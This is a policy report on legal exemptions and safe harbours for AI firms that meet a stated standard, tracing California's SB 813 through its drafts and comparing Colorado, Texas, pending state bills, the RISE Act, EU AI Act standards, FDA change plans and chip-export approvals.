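# Exemptions for AI firms that meet a standard: do they reward safety or paperwork?

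## What these exemptions are and how they are built

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI), and many more proposals, free a company from a legal burden if it shows that it meets a stated standard. The burden may be exposure to lawsuits, a duty to disclose, a government review or the need for a licence. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on private certification of AI systems, gives an example. A developer sells driving software to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family sues both firms. Both respond that a private body approved by the state had certified the software, and that the certificate was in force on the day of the death. Under the draft then before the committee, this defence would have defeated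 the family's claim.

A compliance-conditional exemption lifts a legal burden from a firm that shows it meets a stated standard. Lawyers often use the wider term "safe harbour" for any rule that treats specified conduct as lawful or protected, so that a firm knows in advance whether its conduct qualifies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "conditional liability shields" for exemptions that concern lawsuits.

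### Five design choices

The drafters of such an exemption must decide which burden it lifts, what condition the firm must meet, who checks compliance, what legal effect the protection has, and how a firm loses it. The RISE Act (*S. 2081*), a short U.S. Senate bill from 2025, contains an answer to each.

The exemption shields the developer from civil liability for errors that its AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before release and keep them current: a model card (a technical account of the training data, tests, limits and safeguards) and a model specification (a statement of how the model is meant to behave). It must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It may redact trade secrets that have no bearing on safety if it gives a written reason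 for each redaction.

The bill doesn't name a verifier, this report's term for whoever checks that a firm meets the condition. In practice the developer would judge its own documents, and a court would look at them only after somebody sued. Other schemes give the job to a private auditor or a public agency. A developer that meets the condition gets immunity, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct. It also loses immunity if it fails to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode, but only if that lapse causes the later harm.

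A requirement to publish documents is a process standard, which a firm meets by following procedures and keeping records, whatever the result. An outcome standard requires a measured result, such as a failure rate below a limit. Outcome standards are better for some products, but measurement can be slow. Suppose the condition for the driving software were fewer than one death per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of one per 100 million with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/*r* miles, or 300 million miles without a death. A major new version of the software might restart the count. For rarer and larger harms, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon, it is not feasible to wait for enough data.

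That difficulty partly explains why legislators rely on process. The state laws and bills surveyed in Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* repeatedly refer to two voluntary guides: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A firm can follow either guide from its first day of business, but it can also meet the letter of the standard without reducing the risk, which is known as paper compliance.

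The rules for losing protection vary as much as the conditions for getting it, and older internet law offers a model based on what a company knew and did. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts that an online platform loses its immunity for other people's content under Section 230, a US statute of 1996, if it "materially contributed" to the illegality. It can lose the separate safe harbour for copyright claims if it had "red flag" knowledge of infringement, or if it profited directly from infringing activity that it had the right and ability to control. A similar rule would remove protection from the fleet company, which had seen the safety problems itself. The California draft removed protection only for intentional misconduct, and the committee worried that this would give firms a reason not to look for problems.

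### The burdens in question

An exemption is worth only as much as the burden it lifts. When that burden is exposure to lawsuits, its size is the firm's background liability, meaning the damages the firm would expect to pay for harm without the exemption. Two bodies of law mostly determine this liability.

Negligence is the more general of the two. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, which for a firm means the care a reasonable firm in the same position would have taken. To win, the pedestrian's family must prove that the developer fell short of that standard and that the shortfall caused the death. To decide what was reasonable, courts consult statutes, expert opinion and industry custom. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that a court would probably also consider AI developers' actual practices, as revealed by audits or subpoenas. Van der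 Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breaking a safety rule as powerful or even conclusive evidence of carelessness, whereas following one is only some evidence of care.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only form of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury) that clearly applies to AI developers today. He adds that in an egregious case the family would probably find evidence of carelessness, but finding it costs money and adds uncertainty, which lowers the settlement they can expect and may stop them from suing at all.

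Strict product liability developed partly to address that problem. It depends on whether the product was defective, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a claimant must generally show a defect in manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. The word "strict" is somewhat too strong for cases about design and warnings. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift back towards negligence in these cases, where the claimant has to point to a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning.

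Whether AI counts as a product is unsettled, and many courts have said that software does not. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal court allowed product claims about design features, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot had said. Product liability law applies more easily to the driving software because it is installed in a car.

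Government agencies impose other burdens. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a rule whether or not anyone was hurt, and the money normally goes to the state. Under pre-market review, a firm must submit a product to an agency before selling it, as makers of many medical devices must submit theirs to the US Food and Drug Administration. Under licensing, a firm needs permission to carry out an activity at all, such as training a model above a certain level of capability. An exemption from review or licensing saves time as well as money, and it takes effect before anybody has been harmed. If the driving software's certificate had exempted it from review, the family could still have sued, but no agency would have examined the software before the crash.

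### From immunity to a smaller fine

What the certificate does for the developer in court depends on the legal effect that the legislature attaches to it.

Immunity is the strongest exemption. The family's claim fails however careless the developer was, unless an exception applies, and where the facts are plain a judge can dismiss the case before the family sees any test records. Under an immunity modelled on S. 2081, the family would argue that the developer was reckless or that the published documents were incomplete. The bill does not specify which side must prove whether the documents were complete, and that could decide cases.

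An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even where the claimant's case is otherwise sound. Once the family has proved carelessness, causation and loss, the developer has to prove that the certificate was genuine, covered this software and was in force on the day. If it does, the claim fails despite the carelessness. How close this comes to immunity depends on what the developer must prove. If it only has to produce a certificate, its task is trivial, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee described the defence in its bill as "near total immunity". If it had to prove that it had carried out every step of a long safety framework, the family would have far more to contest.

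A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the court must accept until evidence overturns it. The court would presume that the developer took due care, and the family would have to produce evidence that it did not. The committee's amendments replaced the affirmative defence with a presumption of this type, for developers only. A claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Formally, this changes little, because a family suing in negligence already has to prove carelessness. A presumption matters more if the statute demands unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or if the ordinary rules would have required little proof from the family. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a claimant reach the jury by showing only that a model clearly malfunctioned. Under that rule, the crash alone might be enough to reach the jury, and a presumption of due care could remove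 that advantage.

The next weaker effect is to treat the certificate as relevant evidence. The developer may show it to the jury, the family may attack it, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. Negligence law already works this way by default, so a statute that says so relieves the developer of almost nothing. The version of California's bill that became law in September 2026 goes no further than this. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. Not every state allows even this much. Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, ruled that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in strict product liability cases. Fryc counts that as a minority position among the states. If the pedestrian died in Pennsylvania and the family sued over a defective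 product, the jury would not hear about the certificate.

The weakest effect is a reduced penalty, which leaves the family's compensation unchanged. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes regimes in which a firm can receive a lower penalty, or in some cases immunity, if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for serious or bad-faith conduct. The developer has to prove to the regulator that it did all three. Compliance can also help against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish bad conduct. Fryc reports that following industry standards helps a defendant to show good faith, but that it has failed to protect companies that knew of a remaining risk and neither warned of it nor fixed it. The fleet company would be among those that knew and did neither.

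A single statute can combine these effects. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes full protection from tort claims over users' misuse of a model, for developers that join a private oversight scheme. One variant would limit full protection to incidents below a set size, for example $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, developers would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. The proposal would not cover claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection law. It probably would not cover the pedestrian's death either, since the software failed without anyone misusing it, though another variant would extend the presumption of reasonable care to all tort claims.

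### Exemptions that ask for no conduct, and protection for outsiders

Many AI laws exempt firms for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. A rule that applies only above a certain company size, or above a certain amount of computing power used in training, exempts everyone below the threshold regardless of what they do. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes strict liability for the most powerful AI, but would let a developer return to ordinary fault-based liability in either of two ways. The developer could get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe, or it could supply credible estimates of the computing power its model uses. The estimates might justify a lighter rule, since smaller models may be less dangerous, but they don't show how carefully the developer built the system. When Governor Newsom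 vetoed SB 1047, a California safety bill with similar thresholds, in 2024, he asked whether regulation should instead be based on a system's actual risks.

Other protections have no conditions. According to Tran (2026), *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, the White House's March 2026 framework would have states shield developers from liability when someone else uses their model to break the law. A developer with no safeguards against misuse would get the same protection as one with excellent safeguards.

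In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on AI companies to promise not to sue outside researchers who probe their models for flaws. Such researchers risk civil suits under US copyright law, for instance, if they get round technical access controls. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, drew on public comments for its report chapter *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). Few commenters discussed safe harbours, but among those who did, some doubted that AI firms should have one for harm their systems cause, while a number wanted one for researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten state bills it examined.

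In a comment to NTIA, a policy group called The Future Society warned about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. The certificate in the pedestrian case could have come from months of testing that made the cars safer, or from a folder of documents that didn't change the cars at all. Under a strong exemption, the family loses its claim either way. When does the condition for an exemption improve safety rather than just produce records?

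## Legal protection for AI firms that follow a standard

American law gives AI firms that follow a standard much less protection than legislators have proposed. A 2025 California bill would have blocked almost any injury claim over a certified system, but a year and a half later the state enacted a rule of evidence instead. Colorado passed a defence tied to recognised standards, then replaced the whole act before it took effect. Texas has a defence in force, but it applies only when the state sues. Bills in Congress and several state legislatures would give firms more protection than any of these laws.

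### California's SB 813, version by version

In the 26 March 2025 version of California's SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed that the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would write its own plan for auditing developers. The attorney general could refuse to designate a body with a poor plan, but could not modify the plan.

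This draft contained the affirmative defence that would have defeated the pedestrian family's claim. The defence covered personal injury and property damage claims, except those alleging intentional misconduct, and even an end user could rely on it. The attorney general could revoke a certifying body's designation if a system it certified did significant harm, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the victim would still have no claim against the developer or deployer.

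At the committee's hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with the presumption of due care, which would have left the fleet company with no protection. The amendment also made the developer's protection easy to overcome, because it set no minimum strength for the evidence against the presumption. An engineer's testimony that the tests had skipped night driving might have been enough to leave the family with an ordinary negligence case.

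The version of 5 January 2026 dropped the presumption. It created a state commission to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess and certify AI systems. A body applying for designation had to define an acceptable level of risk, choose metrics for it and set target levels, which brought the bill closer to an outcome standard than any other draft. But a developer that met the targets would have gained no special protection in court. The January 2026 analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists no liability benefit, although its cost estimate still refers to a rebuttable presumption, apparently left over from the earlier text. TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed the bill, complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

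Under the version of 16 June 2026, a redesigned commission would have published two levels of standard for AI systems: a minimum for complying with state law, and an advanced level for systems that substantially exceeded it. This version also gave firms no advantage in court for meeting a standard, beyond what the ordinary law allowed, and a firm would not have been liable just because it fell short of one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a further amendment in its analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026. That amendment, which McNerney had accepted, added the clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence.

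The final bill kept that clause but dropped the commission and its two levels of standard. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set its criteria for designating IVOs. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit in order to develop or use an AI system.

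The clause's legal effect shrank from draft to draft, but the range of lawsuits it covered grew. The 2025 versions concerned personal injury and property damage. The enacted clause, as GovBuddy reproduces it, applies to any lawsuit alleging that developing, modifying or using an AI system caused harm, so it could cover a suit over lost savings or a rejected job application.

The clause makes an audit relevant if it was performed in accordance with a standard identified under the law, even if the developer did not pass. The driving software's developer could tell the jury that an auditor had examined its internal controls, and the family could point to whatever the auditor had criticised. The auditor does not have to be an IVO. It is unclear which standards will count, because the agency's main task is now to set criteria for auditors rather than standards for AI systems.

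The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a meaningful private standard. The enacted clause comes close to putting their view of existing law into statute.

### Colorado's presumption and defence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) concerned "high-risk" systems, which make or play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required developers and deployers (businesses that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using such a system. The act offered firms a presumption and a defence, each with its own conditions.

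A firm that carried out the act's more specific duties earned a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists these duties. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system, publish a statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination, and report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment (a written analysis of a system's purpose, data and risks) and review each system annually, among other things. Most of these duties were compulsory anyway, so the presumption gave a firm some legal protection for obeying the rest of the act but little reason to do anything beyond it.

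The affirmative defence had more requirements. A firm that had violated the act had to discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review, and then cure it. The firm also had to comply with both the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, or with an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had chosen. It had to prove all of this to the attorney general.

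The defence required compliance with a standard, but compliance alone was not enough. Suppose an employer's screening software unlawfully rejected older applicants. The employer could use the defence if its own review caught the problem, it fixed the problem, and it could document its compliance with the two standards. If a newspaper exposed the problem first, the defence would probably have failed, even if the employer had followed NIST faithfully.

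Both protections applied only when the attorney general enforced the act. A rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws, and the employer could not use the presumption or the defence in that lawsuit.

No firm ever relied on either, because the act was replaced before it took effect. It was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). The AI company xAI sued to block the act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. The new law drops the risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado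 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Deployers must instead notify people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Fryc reports that the working group that drafted the revision had already removed the references to outside standards.

Firms still have 60 days to cure a violation, if a cure is possible, before the attorney general sues. They don't have to follow any framework to get this period, but the attorney general can withhold it from firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030. The new law also gives limited protection in discrimination suits, where courts are to divide liability by relative fault. Davis Wright Tremaine note that developers are generally not liable when a deployer uses a system outside its intended or documented purpose. A developer that documents its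 system's purpose clearly should find this protection easier to use, but the rule also gives developers a reason to define that purpose narrowly.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI. For example, a firm may not develop or deploy a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. A court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have cured, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

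The act gives a firm a defence against liability if it discovers its violation in one of four ways: through feedback from somebody who believes a violation has occurred, through testing (including adversarial testing), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only a firm relying on an internal review must also have substantially complied with NIST's profile for generative AI, which supplements NIST's main framework, or with another recognised framework. Fryc describes the act more broadly, as providing a defence for firms that comply with NIST's framework, but a firm that complies fully and never discovers its violation doesn't have this defence.

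In other respects the Texas defence is more generous than Colorado's was. It doesn't expressly require the firm to fix what it found. Feedback may come from anyone, whether or not the firm encouraged it, so the newspaper story in the hiring example could count. On a literal reading, even a letter from the attorney general might count, though a court would probably resist an interpretation that let every defendant escape liability.

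The defence also fits poorly with the prohibitions, most of which depend on intent. Under the act, a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The employer whose software rejected older applicants by accident would therefore not have violated the act or needed a defence. A firm usually knows its own intentions without running a test, though the defence might still help a large company whose management discovers what one of its teams has built.

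Texas law gives firms two further protections without requiring them to do anything. A firm is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, and the court must presume that the firm used reasonable care until evidence shows otherwise. The presumption may matter little, because the prohibitions on private firms concern a firm's intent, not its level of care.

In practice the right to cure may matter more than any of these defences. Before suing a firm, the attorney general must give it 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the firm cures the violation in that time and provides a written statement with supporting documents. A firm would therefore need the discovery defence mainly when it could not cure the violation or chose not to.

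Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, though state agencies may impose extra sanctions on people they license. The defence applies to those enforcement actions, not to ordinary injury suits. If the pedestrian had died in Texas, the family could have sued for negligence, and the developer could not have used the defence against them.

### Bills that would block private lawsuits

Illinois's SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland's HB 712 and Vermont's H 792 would protect firms from victims' claims, which Texas and Colorado did not restrict. A safe harbour against product liability suits is a much larger concession than a defence against state penalties, because it takes compensation away from the person who was hurt. Fryc, who listed all four bills as pending in the first half of 2026, nevertheless describes them as following the Texas approach.

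To qualify, a developer would have to test, evaluate, verify, validate and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices". It would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet describing the system's intended uses and its training data, including the data's source and amount. The sheet would also cover the foreseeable risks, what the developer had done about them, and the results of red teaming (adversarial testing). Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

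Sending a data sheet to the attorney general does not amount to approval, and Fryc's account mentions no duty on the attorney general to check it. In most cases a court would decide, after an injury, whether the developer had followed best practice. That makes the safe harbour less predictable than its name suggests, particularly in an industry whose practices change every few months. The safe harbour would also change what the family had to prove. A jury in a negligence case can find that a whole industry has been careless, but a safe harbour based on industry practice would protect a developer that had tested its driving software as thoroughly as its best competitors, even if all of them tested too little.

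The outcome for the fleet company is harder to predict. It had a much lighter condition to meet, but it had noticed the safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. A court might decide that a company has not implemented a risk management framework if it ignores it.

The federal RISE Act would give AI developers immunity for errors in professional use and require them to publish documents instead of filing them. It would not help the developer of the driving software, because a fleet operator is not a learned professional serving a client. The bill has been before the Senate since 2025 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

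Other proposals give standards a different role. Under Washington's HB 2157, a bill on automated decisions, a firm that follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001 would be presumed to comply with the bill's own rules. New York's S 1169 would require firms to follow NIST's framework or another standard chosen by the attorney general. In its letter opposing the 2026 version of SB 813, TechNet also mentioned an IVO proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5).

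Some enacted laws refer to standards without offering legal protection to firms that follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act (unrelated to the RISE Act) require developers to disclose how they use outside standards, according to Fryc. Montana requires firms that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes such standards into account.

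| Law or bill | Condition | Verifier | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Certificate in force on the day of the injury | Private body designated by the attorney general | Affirmative defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Earlier draft |
| California SB 813, April 2025 amendments | The same certificate | The same private body | Rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only | Earlier draft |
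| California SB 813, January 2026 | Certificate based on an IVO's plan | IVO designated by a state commission | None | Earlier draft |
| California SB 813, June 2026 | Audit against a minimum or advanced standard | AI auditor or IVO | None | Earlier draft |
| California SB 813, as signed | Audit in accordance with an identified standard | AI auditor, not necessarily an IVO | Audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | Law from 1 January 2027 |
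| Colorado SB 24-205, presumption | Compliance with the act's own duties and the attorney general's rules | Firm, then attorney general and court | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in state enforcement | Never took effect |
| Colorado SB 24-205, defence | Discovery and cure, plus NIST and ISO 42001 or an equivalent | Firm, then attorney general and court | Affirmative defence in state enforcement | Never took effect |
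| Texas H.B. 149 | Discovery of the violation; NIST or similar only if an internal review found it | Firm, then attorney general and court | No liability in state enforcement | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712, Vermont H 792 | Developers: testing and a data sheet. Deployers: a risk management framework | No approval step in Fryc's account; a court if sued | Safe harbour from product liability suits | Pending in the first half of 2026 |
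| Federal RISE Act (S. 2081) | Current model card, model specification and documentation for professionals | None named; a court if sued | Immunity for errors in professional use, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Senate bill from 2025 |

### How courts use standards without a statute

Fryc cites no case in which a court applied one of these defences to an AI firm, and courts have had little opportunity to do so. Colorado's defence never took effect, and California's clause does not apply until January 2027. Because of the notice period, the Texas attorney general could not have sued anyone under the new act before March 2026, and a firm that cures its violation in time is not taken to court.

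For now, a firm that follows a standard must rely mostly on the law that predates these statutes. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a South Carolina court described evidence of industry standards and customs as "often highly probative" in defining the standard of care. A federal court in Florida similarly treated advisory guidelines as admissible but not conclusive in *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012).

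Fryc goes further and argues that following widely adopted standards such as NIST's can decide most strict liability cases involving AI. But the cited authority establishes only that many states let a manufacturer show the jury that it followed industry standards, as evidence that its design was reasonable, and the jury can still find the design defective.

Fryc also writes that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care. But the decisions cited on industry standards concern older industries, and none applies NIST's framework to an AI company. Given those decisions, a court would probably admit evidence of whether a company followed the framework, but it is unclear how much weight a jury would give it.

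The limits are clearest when a claimant seeks punitive damages. Fryc lists cases in which compliance did not protect the defendant, including one against General Motors, which had followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons.

Claimants can use the same standards against a firm. SB 813 prevents a court from holding a firm liable solely because it failed to meet one of the law's standards, but it doesn't stop a claimant from offering that failure as evidence alongside other facts. Organisations following NIST's framework are supposed to identify risks, measure them and then manage them. The pedestrian's family could show the jury the framework and ask why the fleet company sent the cars out after identifying the safety problems.

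## Lighter disclosure, review and licensing for AI firms that qualify

When a firm is exempt from a filing, an inspection or a licence application, the regulator loses the information it would have provided. The loss is smaller if the regulator can request the information later or withdraw the exemption. The main examples come from the European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and US controls on AI chip exports.

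### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the firms that develop these systems or sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include those with sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider must manage risks, check its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. The act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for, say, software that screens job applicants.

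Article 40 lets a firm settle much of that question in advance. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write detailed technical standards and publishes references to those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows one of these "harmonised standards" is presumed to meet the act's requirements as far as the standard covers them, so a standard on risk management would not help a provider accused of using biased training data.

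The presumption saves more work for some products than for others. Providers of hiring software assess their own compliance whether or not they follow a standard, so the presumption only makes compliance easier to prove. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, gain more because they may assess themselves if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved.

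For AI inside regulated products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets a stricter condition. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards for toys. A manufacturer whose toy contains a high-risk AI component keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the available standards left out human oversight, the manufacturer would need a notified body to assess the toy.

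When a firm assesses itself, nobody independent reads its technical file before the product goes on sale. But the firm must keep the file for ten years, and authorities can demand it. They can also rebut the presumption, order the firm to fix or withdraw the system, and act against a compliant system that turns out to be dangerous. If the standard is defective, the Commission can remove its reference from the Official Journal, which ends the presumption for every firm that relied on it.

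Firms will have to wait to use most of this. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late delivery of standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. That exemption has no safety condition, and it gives firms a reason not to change old designs.

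The amendments also let compliance with one law replace compliance with another. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where existing product law protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, and it may then limit that requirement. Systems that meet the essential requirements of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products already count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Firms avoid proving the same thing twice, and authorities should lose little as long as the two laws require equivalent protection.

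### Leaving the high-risk class

A provider can avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system is on the act's list of sensitive uses. Article 6(3) allows this if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format could qualify, but software that scores applicants could not, because the act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

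The provider itself verifies that its system is not high-risk. It must write down its assessment before it sells the system and register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but legislators kept it and shortened the form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows the two deleted items: a short summary of the provider's reasons for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the member states where the system was available.

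The provider must still name in its entry which of the four conditions it relies on. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that a vendor regards its software as "preparatory", but not why. The European Union justified the shorter form by saying that these systems pose no significant risk. This assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the deleted summary would have helped outsiders to check.

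National authorities lose less than the public does, since they can still request the full assessment. If an authority decides that a system is high-risk after all, it can order the provider to comply with all the duties and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. But an authority needs a reason to investigate first, and it will now find fewer in the register.

### What signing the general-purpose code gains

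Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the AI Act. They can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, which sets out ways to meet those duties. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies. The European Union states in the 2026 regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

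Signing still has some value. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has also told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code. Other developers must show by their own means that they comply with the law, and they can expect more questions. Meta declined to sign and has the same legal duties as before.

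The regulator gains information from this arrangement because the code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Commission must also assess whether the code covers the act's duties and publish the result. If it found the code inadequate, signing it would no longer be a safe way to show compliance.

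### Medical devices that change after authorisation

Developers often retrain AI systems after release, which is a problem for any scheme that reviews a product only once. Under the AI Act, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. The FDA has developed the same idea in more detail.

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan also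 sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each new version. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, as long as each version finds at least as many strokes as the last one in a specified test, with no more false alarms. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The plan combines a process standard with an outcome standard, and the FDA approves both before the firm relies on them.

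The FDA gives up the chance to see each update's test results before the update reaches patients. It still has the plan, its inspectors can read the manufacturer's records, and the manufacturer must still report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan without a new submission breaks the law, and the agency can act against the device. The test is the weak point, because a worse version could pass if the test scans no longer resemble those of hospital patients. The FDA might then learn of the problem only from injury reports.

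An earlier FDA experiment, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, tied lighter review to the quality of the firm. The agency launched it in 2017 and chose nine participants, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. It planned to assess how well a company managed patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it had a culture of finding problems early. A company that did well could have released lower-risk software with a shorter review, or none, and monitored how the software performed in use.

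The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. In its closing report, the agency concluded that the approach would need new legislation, because existing law required the FDA to judge devices and did not let it judge firms instead. Participants' products still needed authorisation through existing routes, so the pilot could not show whether patients would have been as safe without the usual review.

Pre-Cert would also have given the FDA less information than a change plan does. Under a change plan, the FDA knows which modifications are coming and what test each must pass, whereas under Pre-Cert it would have inferred that a company's next product would be safe from knowing that the company was well run. Withdrawing the exemption would also have been harder, because a company's loss of status would have affected all its future software, including products with nothing wrong with them.

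### Chip exports to approved data centres

The US Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many countries. In October 2024 it extended an older programme, validated end-user status, to foreign data centres. Once the department had approved a data centre, suppliers could ship chips there without a separate licence for each transaction. The buyer had to qualify, but the exemption also spared the seller repeated applications.

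An applicant had to disclose its owners, customers, planned computing capacity, and physical and digital security. It had to explain how it would keep prohibited users from obtaining the chips or accessing them remotely. It also had to accept on-site reviews, and the department could seek assurances from the host government. Officials from several departments assessed the application together. After approval, the data centre had to keep records and report regularly on its use of the chips.

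These conditions gave the government more information about the destination than an ordinary licence application might have, but it lost the chance to stop and examine each shipment. That exchange is reasonable if the main danger is who uses the data centre over several years, but it depends on inspectors noticing when customers or security practices change.

The department could also withdraw the status, and its handling of the older programme shows that a firm can lose it without breaking the rules. In August 2025 the department announced that it would remove the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China after 120 days. It presented the decision as a change of policy, not a penalty for a breach.

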